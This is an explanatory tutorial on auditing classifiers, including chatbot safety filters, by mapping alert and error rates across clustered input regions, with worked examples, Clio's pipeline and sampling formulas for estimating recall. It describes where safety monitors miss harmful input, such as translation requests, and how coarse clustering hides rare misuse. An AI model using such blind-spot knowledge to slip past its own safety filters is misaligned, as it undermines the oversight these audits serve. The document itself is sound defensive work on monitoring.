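# Finding a classifier's blind spots by mapping its alerts and errors across regions of input

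## What a map of alerts and errors shows

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Many classifiers in daily use have only two classes, one of which is for whatever the operator wants to catch, such as spam emails, fraudulent card payments, abusive posts, or requests to a chatbot for dangerous help. When the classifier puts an input in that class, it raises an alert, or "fires". The email then goes to a spam folder, the payment stops, or a moderator gets another item to review.

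A classifier with good overall accuracy may still miss every harmful input of one kind, or raise false alarms throughout another. A coverage map helps an auditor find these faults. The auditor divides the inputs into regions, for example by topic, calculates how often the classifier fires and how often it is wrong in each region, and investigates the regions where the two rates differ.

### From scores to rates

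Most classifiers of this kind produce a score, commonly between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which a score triggers an alert. *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, part of Google's machine-learning course, describes two emails with spam scores of 0.51 and 0.99. Both go to the spam folder at a threshold of 0.5, but only the higher-scoring email does at 0.95. Commercial filters have the same structure. OpenAI's developer guide describes a free moderation service that returns one overall flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories of harm.

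A score is only an estimate. To find out whether a decision was right, the auditor needs a reference label, which is a judgement by a person or another model that the auditor treats as the truth. Each decision, set beside its label, has one of four outcomes:

- a true positive (TP), a harmful input that raises an alert;
- a false positive (FP), or false alarm, a harmless input that raises an alert;
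- a false negative (FN), or miss, a harmful input that raises no alert;
- a true negative (TN), a harmless input that raises no alert.

"Harmful" here means whatever the classifier is meant to catch, such as fraud, abuse or spam. Counts of the four outcomes are enough to calculate every rate that an audit uses.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Alert rate | (TP + FP) / all inputs | share of inputs that raise an alert |
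| Prevalence | (TP + FN) / all inputs | share of inputs that are harmful |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | share of harmful inputs that raise an alert |
| Miss rate | FN / (TP + FN) | share of harmful inputs that raise no alert; 1 − recall |
| False alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | share of harmless inputs that raise an alert |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | share of alerts that are correct |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all inputs | share of decisions that are correct |

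An operator can calculate the alert rate without labels by counting alerts in the logs. Everything else in the table requires someone to judge which inputs were harmful. Apart from prevalence, the rates also apply only to the threshold at which they were measured. According to Google, raising the threshold tends to reduce false alarms and increase misses, and lowering it tends to do the reverse.

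Accuracy is the most familiar of these figures, but it is one of the least useful for rare harms. If 1% of inputs are harmful, a classifier that never raises an alert is right 99% of the time.

### A filter with four regions

The following example is invented, but *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) found the same two kinds of failure in the safety classifiers on Anthropic's chatbot Claude. A filter processes 1,000,000 messages, of which 10,000 are harmful. The auditor has sorted all the messages into four regions and, unrealistically, has a correct reference label for each one.

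| Region | Messages | Harmful | Caught | False alarms | Alert rate | Recall | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and insults | 200,000 | 8,000 | 7,600 | 1,000 | 4.3% | 95% | 0.52% | 88% |
| Job applications | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 4,000 | 4.0% | undefined | 4.0% | 0% |
| Translation requests | 50,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| Everything else | 650,000 | 500 | 400 | 500 | 0.14% | 80% | 0.08% | 44% |
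| All messages | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 5,500 | 1.35% | 80% | 0.56% | 59% |

The bottom row shows what an operator would see without a map. The filter catches 8,000 of 10,000 harmful messages, a recall of 80%. It raises 5,500 false alarms on 990,000 harmless messages, a false alarm rate of about 0.56%. Its accuracy is 99.25%. Many operators would accept these figures and naturally take them to mean that a harmful message on any topic has about a one in five chance of getting through.

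That reading is badly wrong for translation requests, where the filter misses every harmful message. These requests make up 5% of the traffic but account for 1,500 of the filter's 2,000 misses. A region like this, where harmful inputs occur and the classifier seldom or never fires, is called a blind spot. Outside it, recall is 94%. The filter has the opposite fault on job applications, which contain nothing harmful. All 4,000 alerts there are false, and they make up almost three quarters of all false alarms.

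Accuracy and precision can mislead an auditor even when they are computed separately for each region. The filter passes every translation request, including the 3% that are harmful, yet its accuracy there is 97%. In "everything else", fewer than half of the alerts are correct, but the filter raises a false alarm on only about one harmless message in 1,300. Harm is so rare in that region (500 messages in 650,000) that even this low rate produces more false alarms than catches. Low precision may reflect a poor classifier or a low prevalence of harm, and the auditor has to check the false alarm rate to find out which.

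### Why the alert rate needs labels beside it

It would be convenient to run the audit on alert rates alone, since they cost almost nothing. The example has two regions with nearly equal alert rates, threats and insults at 4.3% and job applications at 4.0%. On a chart of alerts they would look like the same kind of place. In the region of threats and insults, the alerts are mostly correct and the filter is doing its job; among job applications they are all mistakes. The reason is visible in the identity that ties the rates together:

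alert rate = prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false alarm rate

For threats and insults, this gives an alert rate of 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.0052, or about 0.043, mostly from correct alerts. For job applications, prevalence is zero, so the whole alert rate of 0.04 comes from false alarms. The alert rate alone therefore cannot determine prevalence, the detection rate, or the false-alarm rate.

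An alert rate of zero is just as ambiguous. Suppose the filter also processed 50,000 recipe requests, none of them harmful, and raised no alerts. Their alert rate would be the same as that of the translation requests. When the alert rate is zero, the false alarm rate must be zero, and so must either prevalence (the region is safe) or recall (the classifier is blind there). Someone has to label requests that raised no alert to find out which.

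Vendors sometimes document a classifier's blind spots. Seven of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's moderation service, including hate and harassment, work only on text, and an image sent without text gets a score of 0 in each of them. An operator who compared average hate scores by type of post would wrongly conclude that image-only posts contained the least hate. The service's performance on text also varies by category. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives each category's area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision and recall over all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. The values range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Some of that spread may come from differences in prevalence, which affects the measure, so the figures are better used as a reason to check the weaker categories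 than as a ranking.

Operators cannot count on misses coming to light on their own. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) contrasts card fraud, which usually comes to light because the customer eventually reports the charge, with hate speech on web pages. A firm that screens pages for hate speech usually never learns that it has passed a hateful one as harmless. Reviewers can check false alarms because each one leaves an alert in the logs, but a miss leaves the same trace as a correct decision to do nothing.

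### Known and unknown unknowns

Whether lowering the threshold would fix the translation problem depends on the missed messages' scores. If the threshold is 0.5 and harmful translations score 0.45, a small reduction catches them but causes more false alarms elsewhere. If they score 0.02, like an ordinary request for a recipe, any threshold low enough to catch them would also flag much of the harmless traffic.

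*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) names this difference. It calls inputs on which a model errs with low confidence known unknowns, and inputs on which it errs with high confidence unknown unknowns. In its example, an image classifier is trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour alone separates the two animals in those pictures, so the classifier may learn to rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. Such a classifier would label white dogs in general as cats, with high confidence. Errors of this kind therefore tend to cluster in one part of the input space, so dividing the inputs into regions may find them.

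The distinction matters for an audit because people often look for errors by reviewing the cases nearest the threshold. This is sensible for known unknowns, but Attenberg and colleagues object that it directs reviewers away from confident errors. For example, a harmful translation with a score of 0.02 would never be among the cases selected this way.

"Unknown unknown" can also mean a kind of failure that nobody anticipated, which is closer to the remark by former US defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld that made the phrase famous. Tamkin and colleagues use it this way, for risks and uses of a chatbot that its provider had not foreseen. Other authors' usage falls between the two meanings. Dietterich (2017), in *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, applies the term to a cause of confident errors, the aspects of the world that a system's models do not capture. Bansal and Weld (2018),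 in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, cite both this usage and the confident-error one. *Beat the Machine* uses the term both for confident mistakes and for kinds of hate speech that the model's builders never considered.

The two meanings of "unknown unknown" often coincide, but an error can fit one without fitting the other. Whether an error is confident depends on the classifier's score, not on whether anyone anticipated it. Once the auditor has found the blind spot in translation requests, it is no longer an unknown unknown in Rumsfeld's sense, because the team knows about it. But until someone repairs the filter, each harmful translation that scores near zero is still a confident error. Conversely, a new type of scam that nobody foresaw may score 0.48, just under the threshold, so it is not a confident error and an ordinary review of borderline cases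 would catch it.

"Blind spot" is also a loose term. Bansal and Weld use it for a region of systematic, confident error and concentrate on false positives, so the job applications could count as a blind spot in their sense too.

### Opposite errors in real moderation models

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) measured how much a model's rates of false alarms and misses can differ. Hu took about 200 items from each of seven public safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and had six open general-purpose language models decide whether to flag each one. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, flagged 85% of the benign items and missed 8% of the harmful ones. OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged 10% of the benign items and missed 54% of the harmful ones. Their accuracies, 54% and 68%, don't show that the first model mostly raises false alarms while the second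 mostly misses harmful items. Both models are small and well behind current systems, so their error rates are weak evidence about the best filters available now.

Miss rates can differ widely between benchmarks, which an average doesn't show. Hu found that OLMo missed 94% of the harmful items from BeaverTails, a collection of prompts and responses covering many types of harm, but 16% of those from XSTest, a set of prompts that tests for excessive caution. Each figure is based on about 100 harmful items and could be off by several points, but the gap is much larger than that. Models built specifically for moderation showed a related pattern. Google's ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four types of harm, raised false alarms on under 4% of benign items but missed half of the harmful ones, including most of those in BeaverTails.

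The study also gives some idea of how often the models are confident when they make errors. Hu simulated having human reviewers check the half of the items on which each model was least confident. On the remaining items, the error rate for Gemma-2-9B, another Google model, was 8%, down from 17% on the full set. For OLMo, it was still 25%, down from 32%. The reviewers would not have seen these remaining errors.

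Weighing the two errors by cost does not remove the need for a map. Hu computes an expected cost as

R = (1 − π) × false alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

where π is prevalence and λ is the cost of a miss relative to a false alarm. At a prevalence of 1%, the same as in the invented filter, OLMo has the lowest cost of the six general-purpose models even when a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm. The arithmetic is sound: harmless inputs are so common that false alarms dominate the total. But an operator who chose a model on that figure alone would end up with the one that misses nearly everything in BeaverTails.

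Small changes in the set-up can shift these rates substantially. The models answered by choosing between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag). When Hu swapped the letters, the direction of error reversed in four of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. On a set of everyday moral judgements, OLMo went from missing 80% of the items it should have flagged to missing 2%, while its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. Rewording the instructions reversed the direction in only one of the twelve combinations. A coverage map therefore describes one version of a classifier with one prompt and one threshold, and the version may change without the operator doing anything. OpenAI, for example, tells developers that it plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and that policies relying on its scores may need recalibration.

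## Dividing the inputs into regions

The four regions in the invented filter example were given. In a real audit, the auditor has to choose the regions, and that choice determines which blind spots the map can show. Dividing the same million messages by length would probably have spread the translation requests over several regions, and no region would have had a recall of zero.

### Attributes, rules and clusters

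The simplest regions come from attributes the operator already records, such as language, policy category or product surface (website, phone app or developer interface). They take almost no work to define, and their meaning stays the same between audits, so the auditor can track a rate over time. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark for the filters that screen chatbot traffic, fixes its categories in advance and gives recall and false alarm rates by domain and type of risk. On requests that test the rules of three American bar associations, Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail had a recall of 30%, 20% and 18%. A law firm could see from these figures that the filter is weak under all three sets of rules.

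Fixed attributes reveal only failures that match divisions someone chose in advance. Dividing inputs by language or policy category, for instance, would not isolate translation requests. A table of policy categories would group requests to translate threats with ordinary threats, which the hypothetical filter catches, so any failures specific to translation could be hidden.

Rules over features are more flexible. A rule is a combination of conditions, such as "contains the word 'translate' and is longer than 200 words". An algorithm can propose thousands of rules and keep the useful ones. The rule itself describes the region, and anyone can apply it to new data and get the same region. But rules need features that people can read. A table of card payments has many, whereas free text has few beyond its words and metadata.

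Clustering embeddings is therefore a natural way to divide text. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list marks a point in space, and a clustering algorithm groups points that lie close together. The main argument for the method is that the groups can include kinds of input nobody had thought of. Its drawbacks are that the boundaries depend on the embedding model, the algorithm and its random starting point, and that somebody then has to work out what each group contains.

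Closeness in an embedding may mostly reflect subject matter. In *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?*, Freyaldenhoven (2026) proves that if a document's words are random draws from a mixture of topics, the average of their embeddings preserves that mixture. A cluster is then a set of documents with similar mixtures. Newer embedding models also take word order into account, so the proof does not apply to them exactly. It is still a reason for some caution, because a question about treating a poisoning and a question about causing one share most of their topics and may well land in the same cluster.

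### How Clio forms and describes clusters

Clio, the system that Tamkin and colleagues built to analyse conversations with Claude, takes the clustering approach. It works in six steps.

1. Extract facets. A facet is one attribute of a conversation. A program computes simple ones, such as the number of turns. A small model, Claude 3 Haiku, writes others, such as a summary of the user's request in at most two sentences and without names.
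2. Embed the summaries. An open embedding model turns each summary into 768 numbers. Because Clio embeds the summary and not the raw conversation, the question that the summarizing model has to answer determines which conversations count as similar.
3. Cluster the embeddings with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with k centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. The number k depends on the size of the dataset and can run to many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact values secret, because they would help abusers work out how much coordinated traffic they could send without forming a cluster of their own.
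4. Title the clusters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads 50 random summaries from inside a cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of at most ten words that sets the cluster apart from its neighbours.
5. Build a hierarchy. Clio embeds the names and descriptions, sorts the clusters into neighbourhoods of about 40, and has Claude propose broader categories for each neighbourhood. Claude removes duplicates, assigns every cluster to the best-fitting category, and renames the categories to match their final contents. The process repeats until the top level is short enough to read.
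6. Show the result. An algorithm called UMAP gives each conversation a place on a two-dimensional map. An analyst can colour the clusters by any other facet or rate, such as the share of conversations in Spanish, the share of refusals, or a safety classifier's scores.

Colouring the display by alert rate shows where the classifier raises alerts, but a coverage map also needs an estimate of where it should raise them. Tamkin and colleagues had a model judge how harmful each conversation was. By comparing these judgements with the alerts, they found harmful translations that the classifier had missed and job applications that it had wrongly flagged.

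To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations in 15 languages, each belonging to one of 20 known categories. Clio summarized and clustered the conversations without using the categories, then assigned each cluster to the best-fitting category. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Accuracy varied little by language, from 93% in Georgian to 95% in English. It fell to 84% on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful subjects, in 18 categories. The researchers attribute the drop partly to overlap between the categories and partly to Claude's evasiveness, which affected Clio's analysis and the quality of the test conversations.

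For a safety audit, 84% is the more relevant figure, and even that test was easier than an audit. The categories held about 1,000 conversations each on average, and a cluster counted as correct if it reached the right broad category. A high score is good evidence that the pipeline keeps subjects apart, but weak evidence that it would isolate a rare kind of harm. A manual check on real conversations was also encouraging. Across 183 clusters, an average of 3% of conversations did not clearly belong where Clio had put them.

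The method is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that 100,000 conversations of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) each would cost $48.81 at 2024 prices, with $45.00 for extracting facets, $3.75 for titling clusters and $0.06 for building the hierarchy. Nearly all of the cost comes from reading each conversation once, so longer conversations cost more. The invented filter's million messages would cost at most about $490, and less if they were shorter than 1,000 tokens.

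Protecting privacy limits how small a region can be. In ordinary use, Clio discards clusters with too few accounts or conversations. Anthropic turns this safeguard off for safety work and restricts who may read the results. The privacy risk is real, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from this kind of summary. *Urania* (2025), a later system that also uses k-means, outputs only keywords that several conversations share, which allows a formal privacy guarantee. Both safeguards tend to hide rare inputs first, so an auditor working from protected summaries is unlikely to find small blind spots.

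### Regions made of rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues' Descriptive Space Partitioning builds regions out of rules instead. It starts with the inputs that a classifier has put in one chosen class with high confidence (above 0.65 in the experiments). An auditor looking for blind spots would choose the "harmless" class, where errors are confident misses, rather than "harmful", where they are confident false alarms.

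A standard algorithm for finding frequent patterns supplies the candidate rules. Each rule q then gets a weight, and lower is better:

g(q) = λ₁g₁(q) − λ₂g₂(q) + λ₃g₃(q) − λ₄g₄(q) + λ₅g₅(q)

The five parts are:

- g₁, the distance in features between the inputs that the rule covers and their average;
- g₂, the distance in features between those inputs and the averages of the other rules;
- g₃ and g₄, the same two distances for the classifier's confidence scores;
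- g₅, the number of conditions in the rule.

The λs set the balance between them. A good rule is short enough to read and covers inputs that resemble each other, differ from the rest, and have similar confidence scores. The reasoning is that if a classifier gives similar scores to two similar inputs, it probably uses the same logic on both, so if it gets one wrong, it is likely to get the other wrong too.

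The method looks for a set of rules that covers every input at the lowest total weight. This is the weighted set cover problem, which is too hard to solve exactly at scale, so the method uses a greedy algorithm that repeatedly adds the rule covering the most new inputs per unit of weight until every input is covered. An input covered by several rules goes to the rule with the nearest average. Lakkaraju and colleagues show that, for N inputs, the total weight is at most ln N times the lowest possible. With 10,000 inputs that factor is about 9, which is too loose to justify the method, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

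Those experiments measured whether the errors gathered in a few regions, using entropy:

H = −Σ sₚ log₂ sₚ

where sₚ is the share of all errors that fall in region p. Entropy is 0 when every error is in one region, and it is highest when the errors are spread evenly. In the four-region example, threats and insults account for 20% of the filter's misses, translation requests for 75% and everything else for 5%, which gives an entropy of 0.99. If the auditor had assigned messages to four regions of the same sizes at random, the misses would have followed the sizes (20%, 10%, 5% and 65%), and the entropy would have been about 1.42. The real regions are 30% lower.

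Lakkaraju and colleagues found a similar gap on film reviews, subjective and objective sentences, Amazon reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. Their partitions had 32 to 37% lower entropy than random partitions with the same number and sizes of regions, and lower entropy than k-means partitions based on the features, the confidence scores, or both. In the pictures, three of the regions corresponded to white chihuahuas, white cats and brown dogs. The training data had included white cats but only black dogs, and the classifier made few confident errors on the white cats. A search that concentrates its labels where it has already found errors can exploit such differences.

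The random comparison is essential because entropy also falls when one region is very large. A single region containing every input would score a perfect 0. Entropy also depends on the number of errors in each region, not the error rate, so a large region can dominate it without having an unusually high error rate. The experiments were also favourable to the method, because in three of the four datasets Lakkaraju and colleagues had created the errors by removing whole groups from the training data, and they knew every true label. Errors in a live system may be more scattered, and an auditor can only estimate the entropy from a labelled sample.

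### How large a region should be

A region that is too large can hide a blind spot by averaging its errors with results from inputs the classifier handles well. For example, if the auditor of the invented filter has no region for translation requests, those requests end up in "everything else", and a high error rate on them may not show up in that region's average.

| Region | Messages | Harmful | Caught | Alert rate | Recall |
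|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation requests | 50,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 650,000 | 500 | 400 | 0.14% | 80% |
| Merged region | 700,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 0.13% | 20% |

In the merged region, the alert rate hardly changes and recall drops to 20%, which is not the recall of either part. An auditor with perfect labels would notice that something was wrong, but might conclude that the filter is weak on miscellaneous messages in general and lower the threshold. An auditor with only a sample might notice nothing, because a thousand random messages from the merged region would include about three harmful ones, compared with about thirty in a thousand translation requests.

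The blind spot disappears if the translation requests are grouped with "threats and insults". In the combined region, the filter catches 7,600 of 9,500 harmful messages, a recall of 80%, the same as its recall on all traffic. This could easily happen in an audit by policy category if most of the harmful translations were threats.

Small regions, on the other hand, may get too few labels. If the auditor divides the million messages into 1,000 clusters and has 10,000 labels to distribute, each cluster gets ten. In a cluster where 3% of messages are harmful, a sample of ten will contain no harmful messages about three times in four, and the auditor then can't estimate recall at all. The number of harmful messages in the sample matters more than the total number in the region, so a region where harm is rare has to be larger or get more labels.

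One remedy for noisy estimates in small regions is to pull them towards a global estimate, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) does when it calibrates a safety detector separately for each cluster. The estimate for a cluster with many labels depends mostly on that cluster's own data, while a cluster with no labels gets exactly the global estimate. This reduces noise, but it could hide a blind spot with few labels, because its estimated recall would be close to the average. An auditor who uses this method should also show the raw counts.

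A hierarchy such as Clio's is a better compromise. Alert rates need no labels, so the auditor can compute them for every small cluster. The auditor can label inputs from the broader categories in the first round, then from the clusters inside any category that looks suspicious in later rounds.

How many regions people can tell apart is a separate question. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Balancing Complexity and Informativeness in LLM-Based Clustering*, sorted Twitter users' profile texts into between 2 and 50 clusters and had a language model name them. They then asked the model to match profiles to clusters by name alone. Its accuracy fell as the number of clusters rose, and they judged 16 to 22 clusters the best compromise. That range applies to a flat list of names for very short texts. Measuring more than 20 regions is still reasonable in a hierarchy, because its readers never have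 to compare thousands of names at once.

### Rare inputs in large clusters

Raising the number of clusters does not guarantee that a rare kind of input gets its own cluster. The objective in k-means is to minimize the total squared distance between the points and their centres, and large groups dominate that total. Suppose one more centre could reduce the squared distance by 0.1 for each of 100,000 ordinary messages, or by 2 for each of 500 unusual ones. Splitting the ordinary messages would reduce the total by 10,000 and separating the unusual ones would reduce it by 1,000, so splitting the ordinary messages meets the objective better.

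Researchers call this tendency towards clusters of similar size the uniform effect. *Hearing Lips in Noise* (2023) describes how the centres of small clusters gradually move into a large one. *Clustering* (2018) adds that k-means may cut through a dense cloud of points while including others that are far away. The usual remedy is to use more clusters than seem necessary. In *Clustering of imbalanced high-dimensional media data* (2017), k-means failed to recover three groups of unequal size when set to find three clusters. When set to find six, it isolated both small groups and split the large one into four pieces, which a later step could merge. According to *Imbalanced Data Clustering using Equilibrium K-Means* (2024), this approach requires a lot of computation on large datasets, while giving small clusters extra weight instead makes the result sensitive to outliers.

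An auditor who suspects a particular problem can also filter the inputs before clustering them. Clio has a screening step in which a model answers a yes-or-no question about each conversation, and Anthropic used it before the 2024 US elections to select conversations about politics. In the invented example, harmful translations are 0.15% of all messages but 3% of translation requests, so they are much more likely to form their own clusters if the auditor clusters only translation requests. But no choice of settings helps find a single case. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot find one isolated example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

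A blind spot may also straddle the boundary between two regions and look mild in both. In *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for where two sets of road tests differ before they draw any boundaries. They average a measure of difference over the nearest neighbours of each recorded scenario, keep the neighbourhoods where the average is statistically significant, and form separate regions from these. An auditor could do the same with error rates, but would need labels throughout the input space and, like Lu and colleagues, a correction for multiple comparisons.

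### Misleading titles and flat maps

A cluster's title can be accurate but not specific enough for an auditor. Tamkin and colleagues' reviewers judged 99% of titles accurate on ordinary conversations and 96% on conversations that safety tools had flagged. The titles that failed on flagged conversations usually described the type of harm too generally. This is a problem for an audit, which needs specific titles most for clusters of flagged conversations.

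Cluster descriptions look less accurate under stricter measures. In *COMPREHEND*, Balakrishnan, Shetty and colleagues (2026) scored how much of a cluster's description held for prompts sampled from that cluster. EvalTree, an established method that clusters first and writes names afterwards, scored 22.6 out of 100. Their own method scored 41.7, so more than half of its average description still did not hold for the sampled prompts. Their method pairs up all the prompts in the way that makes the total similarity within pairs as high as possible. A model then writes the most specific request that both prompts in each pair contain. The method repeats this with the results, level by level, until one description is left. The test used only 256 prompts and a language model as judge, so the gap between the methods is more informative than either score.

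Titles also depend on which examples the titling model reads. In *Using language models to label clusters of scientific documents* (2025), the titles of highly cited papers often made poor labels because those papers were unrepresentative of their clusters. An auditor would make a similar mistake by titling a cluster from its highest-scoring messages. Titling from a random sample is safer, and the auditor should also read a random sample before acting on any title.

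The two-dimensional map needs even more care, because reducing 768 numbers to two loses information. *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualizations* (2025) proves that in many cases no map with a fixed number of dimensions can keep neighbours close and everything else apart. Yet *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) finds that analysts commonly treat the distances between clusters on such maps as meaningful.

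A plot can also show clear gaps between clusters that barely exist in the data. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) describes how this happens with t-SNE, a popular alternative to UMAP. Adding the same amount to every squared distance between data points leaves t-SNE's output unchanged. If that amount is large enough, the points become almost equally far apart and the data has almost no clusters, but the plot still shows them clearly separated. In the paper's experiments, t-SNE also tended to place distant outliers in the main clusters, which would make the most unusual inputs look ordinary.

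The proof does not cover UMAP, the method Clio uses, but UMAP has similar faults. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026), Nylund, Correll and Padilla ran UMAP repeatedly on 31 datasets. On some of them, the number of visible clusters changed from run to run. On a featureless cloud of random points, every run produced almost the same map, with the same false patches of high and low density, so repeating a run does not always expose false patterns. Nylund and colleagues suggest adding a little noise to the data, or leaving some of it out, before each run. A simpler precaution is to compute every rate from clusters in the full embedding, as Clio does, and use the map only for browsing.

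### Testing a finding under a different clustering

An auditor should trust a blind spot less if it depends on one particular clustering. The standard check is to cluster again with something changed and measure the agreement. In *Moving Past Single Metrics*, Miller and Alexander (2025) reclustered 30,000 Twitter profiles with 100 different random seeds, with 100 random selections of 80% of the profiles, and with 100 random selections of 80% of the embedding's dimensions. They compared each result with the original by adjusted mutual information, which is 1 for identical clusterings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

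Miller and Alexander also varied the number of clusters from 1 to 20. For each new cluster, they calculated the largest share of its members that came from a single cluster at the previous setting, then averaged these shares. An average near 1 means that the old clusters have just split, while a low average means that their members have been reshuffled. They conclude that no single number of clusters is best. Some instability is normal when there are many clusters. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) clustered a language model's vocabulary five times at each of several settings and found that agreement between the runs fell as the number of clusters rose, though it stayed far above chance.

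An average stability score over all clusters doesn't show whether a particular cluster is stable. To check a single cluster, the auditor can use the Jaccard index, which is the number of inputs in both of two versions of the cluster divided by the number in at least one. *The effect of measurement error on clustering algorithms* (2020) counts a cluster as stable if the index averages more than 0.7 over 50 resampled datasets. Changing the clustering method is a harder test than resampling the data. *Cities cluster into growth regimes that propagate shocks* (2026) sorted 8,808 urban areas into 17 clusters, of which 11 passed the resampling test and only four were stable across clustering methods.

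For an audit, though, the clusters can change as long as the finding holds. To test this, the auditor can mark the known misses, cluster again with half and then twice as many clusters, and repeat this with a different embedding model. Each time, the auditor checks whether the misses are still concentrated in a few clusters with low recall, more than they would be in random clusters of the same sizes. If the translation requests split into five clusters and the filter misses nearly everything in all five, the filter still has the same blind spot.

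Changing the facet is different from changing the embedding model. Clio may group requests to translate threats with other translations if it summarizes the task, but with other threats if it summarizes the topic. In the second case, the blind spot may be hidden in a region with good overall recall. That would mean topic is the wrong way to divide the inputs for this fault, not that the finding was false.

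## Labelling a sample and estimating error rates in each region

After the auditor has drawn the regions, someone has to judge which inputs in them are harmful. Labelling a million messages is usually too expensive, so the auditor labels a sample. The sampling method determines which errors the auditor can find.

### Why reviewing alerts is not enough

Alerts are the easiest inputs to label because there are few of them and moderators often review them anyway. In the invented example, a team that read all 13,500 alerts would find 8,000 harmful messages and 5,500 false alarms. It would know the filter's precision exactly (59%) and would discover that every alert on a job application was false. But it would find none of the 2,000 misses and would read no translation requests. Recall calculated from the team's labels would be 100%, because the team would have labelled only messages that the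 filter had flagged.

In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million news-site comments that people had already labelled for toxicity. The filter removed about 57,000 comments, 58% of which were toxic. A review of only the removed comments would have produced that percentage but not the filter's recall. The full set contained about 100,000 toxic comments, so recall was only 33%, although accuracy was nearly 95%.

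To estimate recall, the auditor needs labels from both sides of the threshold:

estimated recall = A × a / (A × a + B × b)

Here A is the number of inputs that raised an alert, and B is the number that did not. The values a and b are the shares of harmful inputs in a sample from each group. For the keyword filter, a is 58% and b is 4.1%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) points out that this estimate is slightly biased because it is a ratio of uncertain numbers, but the bias shrinks as the samples grow.

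The expensive part is b. In the invented example, only 2,000 of the 986,500 messages without an alert are harmful, about one in 500.

### Uniform, stratified and weighted samples

In a uniform sample, every input has the same chance of selection. The harmful share of the sample then estimates the harmful share of the traffic with no further calculation. The trouble is the number of labels. Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show that the number n needed to estimate a recall of R with standard error w is about

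n = R(1 − R) / (w² × prevalence)

The invented filter has a recall of 80% and a prevalence of 1%. Measuring that recall to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, would take about 24,600 labels, of which about 246 would be on harmful messages. At a prevalence of 0.1%, it would take ten times as many labels in total. Estimating accuracy takes far fewer labels, because its sample-size formula does not divide by prevalence.

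A uniform sample is even less useful for comparing regions. A sample of 10,000 labelled messages would include about 500 translation requests, 15 of them harmful, and 6,500 messages from "everything else", five of them harmful. The filter would have missed about one of those five.

Stratified sampling lets the auditor choose how many labels each part of the traffic gets. The auditor divides the inputs into groups, called strata, samples each one separately, and weights each result by the size of its stratum:

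overall rate = Σ (Nₕ / N) × pₕ

where Nₕ is the number of inputs in stratum h, N is the total, and pₕ is the rate in the sample from that stratum. For a coverage map, the natural strata are the regions, each divided into inputs with and without an alert.

If the auditor wants the most precise estimate of the overall rate, each stratum should get labels in proportion to Nₕ × √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)), which gives more labels to larger strata and to strata with rates closer to 50%. Among messages that raised no alert in the invented filter, this rule gives translation requests 34% of the labels, compared with 5% in a uniform sample. Estimating the overall share of misses to within a fifth of its value would then take about 15,000 labels instead of 47,000.

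The rule depends on the rates the auditor is trying to measure. It assigns no labels to job applications, which is correct only because they contain nothing harmful. Wei and colleagues recommend starting with a pilot that labels a fixed number of inputs in every stratum, then using the estimated rates to allocate the remaining labels. They add one imaginary harmful item and one imaginary harmless item to each stratum's pilot results, so a stratum whose pilot finds no harm still gets some labels. In their simulations, the best designs needed about half as many labels as uniform sampling.

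Wei and colleagues formed their strata from a second classifier's scores. If those scores are poor, the auditor wastes labels, but the estimate stays unbiased because people supply the labels and the estimate weights each stratum by its size. The best allocation for estimating the overall rate can leave a small region with very few labels, so an auditor who wants a map should also set a minimum number of labels for each region.

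Weighted sampling gives each input its own probability of selection, usually higher for inputs with higher risk scores. The auditor then weights each selected input by the inverse of that probability. For example, a message with a 1 in 100 chance of selection counts as 100 messages when it is selected. Averaged over many samples, it counts as 1/100 × 100 = 1 message, as it would in a full count. The same calculation works for any probability above zero, so the estimated totals are correct on average however uneven the selection is.

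Leaving out the weights can badly distort the results. Suppose the auditor labels one in ten of the invented filter's alerts and one in a hundred of the other messages. The sample would contain about 800 caught messages and 20 misses, an apparent recall of 98%. Weighting the caught messages by 10 and the misses by 100 gives 8,000 caught and 2,000 missed, which is the true recall of 80%.

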